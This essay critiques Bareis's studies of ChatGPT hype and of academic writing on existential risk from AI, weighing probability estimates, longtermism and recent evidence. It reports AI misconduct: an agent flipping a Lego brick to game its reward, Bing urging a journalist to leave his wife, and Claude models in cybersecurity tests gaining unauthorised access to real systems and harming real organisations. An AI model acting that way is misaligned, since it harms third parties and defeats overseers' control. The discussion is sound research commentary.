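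Fascination with the uncanny followed. Musk called ChatGPT "scary good", and in February 2023 the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. The press then described a battle between technology giants. In Bareis's account, the hype peaked with open letters about catastrophe and promises of an almost unimaginably good future.

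Bareis argues that OpenAI triggered the hype by releasing an unfinished product and testing it on the public. In his account, business leaders and well-known thinkers made the stakes seem higher, journalists and users spread the excitement, and politicians took up the same themes. He calls the audience a "complicit bystander". He concludes that the hype took up attention that people could have given to misinformation or to who owns the models and data.

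Bareis's material suggests less central direction than his phrase "well-orchestrated social phenomenon" implies. He found that the talk of battle came more from *The New York Times* than from the chief executives. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. The newspaper's role is the study's most interesting result, because it shows journalists adding a theme of their own instead of just repeating what companies told them.

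Bareis's samples limit how far his findings generalise. His three search terms produced 866 results, including duplicates, and he selected the final 86 articles by hand for their focus on chatbots' abilities. One newspaper cannot represent the press, and he does not report how many articles were sensational or sober. He chose the 17 men partly because they refer to one another, which helps explain why they look like a closed circle. He could also have chosen differently, as the preprint, *Ask Me Anything!*, listed 19 men, including the investor Peter Thiel and the philosopher Toby Ord, who are missing from the published version.

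### Hype or a useful product?

Bareis takes ChatGPT's growth to about 100 million users by February 2023 as a sign of frenzy, but a very useful product would also have spread quickly. He cannot tell the two explanations apart with his method, because he examines how people talked about chatbots but not what they did with them or whether they kept using them. He acknowledges leaving out investment and stock prices, but data on use would matter more here.

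The article compares ChatGPT with BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta released three months earlier, in August 2022. BlenderBot also made factual errors, and it flopped, although Meta was far better known than OpenAI. Bareis emphasises that OpenAI was willing to release a flawed system and seize the market. But Meta had also released one, so ChatGPT may have succeeded simply because people found it better.

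More than a billion people now use AI, which is hard to attribute to a media spectacle that began four years ago. Bareis's remark that language models naturally have trouble with logic also looks outdated, since AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Some of the early enthusiasm was therefore justified. This does not refute the whole study, because a useful technology can still attract foolish promises, as the internet did in the 1990s, but a critic has to examine those promises one by one.

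In the preprint, Bareis defined hype as the emotional promotion of an "opportunistically exaggerated" future. The published version adds the word "implausible", so anyone who calls a claim hype must now judge how likely it was to come true. Yet Bareis also argues that evidence and rational criticism miss the point, because hypers do not care about truth. He recommends denying them a stage or, if one must criticise them, questioning their authority to speak. That advice may reduce publicity for empty claims, but it would also silence someone whose bold forecast was right.

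A fairer test would be to compare each forecast in his material, including its timeframe, with what happened. Gates wrote in March 2023 that AI was as revolutionary as mobile phones and the internet. That judgement looks much better today than the speculation that chatbots would soon make language teachers obsolete.

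## What Bareis says about existential risk from AI

In his study of ChatGPT, Bareis placed open letters warning of catastrophe at the peak of the hype. In one such appeal in 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Later that year, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, urged world leaders to treat extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examine how well academic papers support such warnings. They find the support so poor that they advise policymakers to concentrate on the effects AI is having now.

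An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, even if people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Bareis and colleagues mostly discuss these outcomes together, as cases of AI escaping human control.

### Eighty-one papers

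The German research ministry funded the review as part of a larger project. According to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, the team also planned to interview experts and run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of the others' answers.

On 27 September 2024, Bareis and two colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly publications. They looked for texts that combine AI with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mention "rogue" or "uncontrollable" AI. The search produced 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers themselves. At least two of the three read each of these 81 papers, using a shared coding sheet.

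They chose the two databases because they expected strict entry standards to ensure carefully argued papers. Since nobody can yet test whether AI will escape control, they examined the assumptions that make this future seem plausible, as vision assessors do. They asked how the papers define AI and link it to existential risk, how the papers handle time and probability, and which material and political conditions they discuss.

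### What kind of AI?

Many of the papers measure AI against people by citing the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation), victories at chess and Go, or scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Bareis and colleagues object that success in a closed game or test does not show general ability.

Other authors define dangerous AI by its sentience or motives. Beltramini equates intelligent machines with sentient ones, and Harvey expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues reply that better algorithms need not produce consciousness, a question that philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed for decades. They add that these authors often switch from AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI) without explaining how one leads to the other. Some authors expect AGI to be conscious as well as to match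 people at mental work, but Bareis and colleagues consider AGI more a "mindset" than a theory.

Their criticism is fair to some papers, but a warning about AI need not involve consciousness. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, one of the 81 papers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that none of their arguments depend on AI having real beliefs or desires. They also draw on experiments, including one in which researchers wanted an AI agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. An AI system can pursue the wrong goal in this way whether or not it is conscious.

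The vagueness of AGI is a weakness, but it does not remove the danger. According to *Defining dangerous AI* (2025), the usual concept of AGI may be a poor fit for the systems that threaten humanity, in which case AI could be dangerous without being AGI.

### Dates and percentages

Forecasts are common in the 81 papers. Several authors cite a survey in which experts, on average, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues call such figures "technologies of distance", a phrase from the historian Theodore Porter. In their view, the numbers look objective, make authors seem like experts and put pressure on readers to act. Other papers describe a sudden leap to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which also suggests that little time is left.

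One of their examples is a claim by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that a new kind of AI could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. The original is more cautious. It starts from four estimates by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, all of which assume that AGI exists:

- a 40% chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones
- a 65% chance that, if so, some systems will seek power
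- a 40% chance that this power-seeking then grows until it permanently disempowers humanity
- a 95% chance that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe

Multiplying the four estimates gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that "language agents" are safer because these programs plan with a language model and store their goals and plans as sentences people can read. If language agents divide the first and third estimates by ten and halve the second, the result is 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95, or about 0.05%. Smaller reductions give 1.9%.

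Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer both results as illustrations, after explaining that they find precise probabilities hard to assign. Bareis and colleagues report only the lower result and leave out these reservations. The original calculation still gives them some support, because its result changes almost fortyfold depending on what counts as a "very substantial" reduction. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk by 2070 also rose from roughly 5% to more than 10% within a year, as *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* recounts. But readers of such a calculation can at least identify which step they dispute, which they can't do when a future is just called implausible.

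### Longtermism

Bareis and colleagues link these calculations to longtermism, which they describe as the view that the lives of all possible future people are more valuable than those of people alive today. They rely here on Émile P. Torres, a prominent critic. William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who developed longtermism, defines it more modestly as the idea that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. He and Hilary Greaves also defend a stronger version, in which effects on the far future matter most because future people could be extremely numerous. They do not claim that each future person counts for more than a living person, so the description by Bareis and colleagues fits the stronger version only if it compares the total value of the two groups' lives.

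People who aren't longtermists can also worry about AI, since extinction within decades would kill people who are alive now. According to a forum summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, the longtermist case is stronger when the risk is lower. Suppose that every century has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving this century is then worth 1/r centuries on average, so removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth 0.01/r centuries. That is one century if the risk is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

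### What the papers leave out

Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data, server farms, investors and political support that AI needs. Most authors describe AI as if it developed by itself. Bareis made the same complaint about national strategies. He and his colleagues suspect that catastrophe looks more likely when one ignores everything that could slow AI down.

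Thorstad is one of their few exceptions. In a paper against the idea of runaway machine intelligence, he argues that resources and physics will limit progress, and points to slower hardware growth and declining research productivity. Another exception is Leggett, who compares an uncontrollable AI to corporate capitalism, a machine that already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal, the return on capital.

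### The checklist and the verdict

Bareis and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist for analysts, policymakers and academics. In shortened form, readers should ask:

- Does the author infer general ability from games and benchmarks, or equate machines with people?
- Does the argument move from AI to AGI, and what would prove that AGI had arrived?
- What kind of growth does the author assume, and does the author treat catastrophe as something one can calculate?
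- Does the author consider economics, infrastructure, ownership and regulation?
- Does the author, or the author's employer, have an interest in drawing attention to AI?

These questions are more useful than Bareis's rules for journalists because most of them are about the argument rather than the speaker. They work equally well on a company's promise that AI will soon cure all diseases.

Bareis and colleagues regard these futures as "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. They take the term from David Brock, who uses it for problems "it would be nice to have" in place of the agonies of the present. They value speculation for opening up new ways of thinking, but want it to start from real constraints, such as conflicts over chips, financial bubbles and the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few hands.

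### Does the verdict follow?

Bareis and colleagues draw a conclusion about the future of AI from evidence about 81 papers, but a danger can be real even if academics argue for it badly. They note that risk usually means the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so even an unlikely extinction could deserve attention. They could reply that, by this reasoning, anyone can claim attention by inventing a big enough disaster. That is a good reason to demand evidence, but it does not show that the probability of extinction is negligible.

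The search also missed much of the relevant evidence. Many researchers who study whether AI systems deceive people or evade control publish preprints or company reports, which the two databases largely omit. Bareis and colleagues cite a 2023 preprint by Rose Hadshar that reviews the evidence on power-seeking AI, but they do not assess that evidence. Even so, when Bareis's university, Fribourg, announced the study in Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), it used the heading "Let's ask science". In their defence, Bareis and colleagues set out to study peer-reviewed work, and lawmakers have reason to be wary of claims that have not been peer reviewed. They also acknowledge that the databases do not contain every view, though the missing views they have in mind are those of critics.

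Bareis and colleagues write "many", "few" or "a considerable proportion" without giving counts, so how common the faults are is hard to judge. For definitions based on consciousness, autonomy and similar traits, they name nine examples, about a tenth of the papers, and do not state how many more there are. They have published the *Full list of literature corpus* (2025), so another team could count the faults.

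The question about interests needs care, since people can gain from a true warning. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their paper online, they disclosed that they were fellows at the Center for AI Safety, yet they argued that the risk was lower than others thought. One could ask the same question about the review by Bareis and colleagues. ITAS describes early attention to AI's risks as "crucial for their economic success", meaning the success of AI technologies, but that is no reason to dismiss the review's findings.

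They also misjudge who takes which side on existential risk. They write that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen's 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas he opposes, and Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Another of their examples is a Californian safety bill, which the governor vetoed.

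Their practical argument is that attention is limited, so time spent on remote catastrophes leaves less for present harms. Swoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, call this the distraction argument and examine it alongside two others, one about human frailty and one about "checkpoints" at which people could still intervene. They observe that scholars have rarely treated such scepticism rigorously. If a weak literature discredited a position, it would discredit the sceptics' position too.

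The distraction argument requires evidence that one concern displaces the other, and Bareis and colleagues offer none. Sometimes extinction is the concern that gets displaced. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a journalist recalls not writing about extinction because mass unemployment and the politics of data centres seemed more pressing. One law can also address both, as the EU AI Act does in its rules for the most powerful models.

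### Evidence since 2024

AI has advanced faster since Bareis and colleagues stopped collecting papers, sixteen months before their review appeared. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a person. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, that length has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, although the post's author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) records that AI agents can now recreate some complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks.

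AI is also speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's evaluators tentatively attribute 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. They found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

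Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Thorstad could still be right that limits will eventually stop progress. He doubts that growth can continue until machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice, and one fast year cannot settle whether it can. But he also observed that progress was slowing, a claim Bareis and colleagues repeat in their conclusion, and this is no longer true of AI research.

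Researchers can now also study real failures of control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

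In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one incident happened in January 2026 and that the company found it only in August. This is a problem for the checkpoints argument, since people can only intervene if they notice a failure. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

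Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This shows that capable systems sometimes cross boundaries to finish a task, so the worry about control now has an empirical basis, though it doesn't prove that AI will seek power over humanity. It also counts against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's hope that plain-language instructions would all but eliminate the problem of wrong goals.

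METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) nevertheless agrees with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm in July 2026. The main reason it gives is that the models' abilities were limited, rather than that training or safeguards had made them safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about automated research, but says the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both reviews agree with Bareis and colleagues that catastrophe is not imminent. But the models' limited abilities are a poor reason to give the subject low priority while those abilities are growing so fast.

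Other parts of the review are still sound. METR's estimate of acceleration relies largely on tasks with clear answers, so the warning about inferring general ability from benchmarks still applies. AGI remains ill-defined, and METR could measure the acceleration without settling what AGI means. The incidents also support the complaint about missing conditions, because they depended on faulty test environments and decisions to switch off safeguards, as well as on the models. Corporate power also affects what evidence is available, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.
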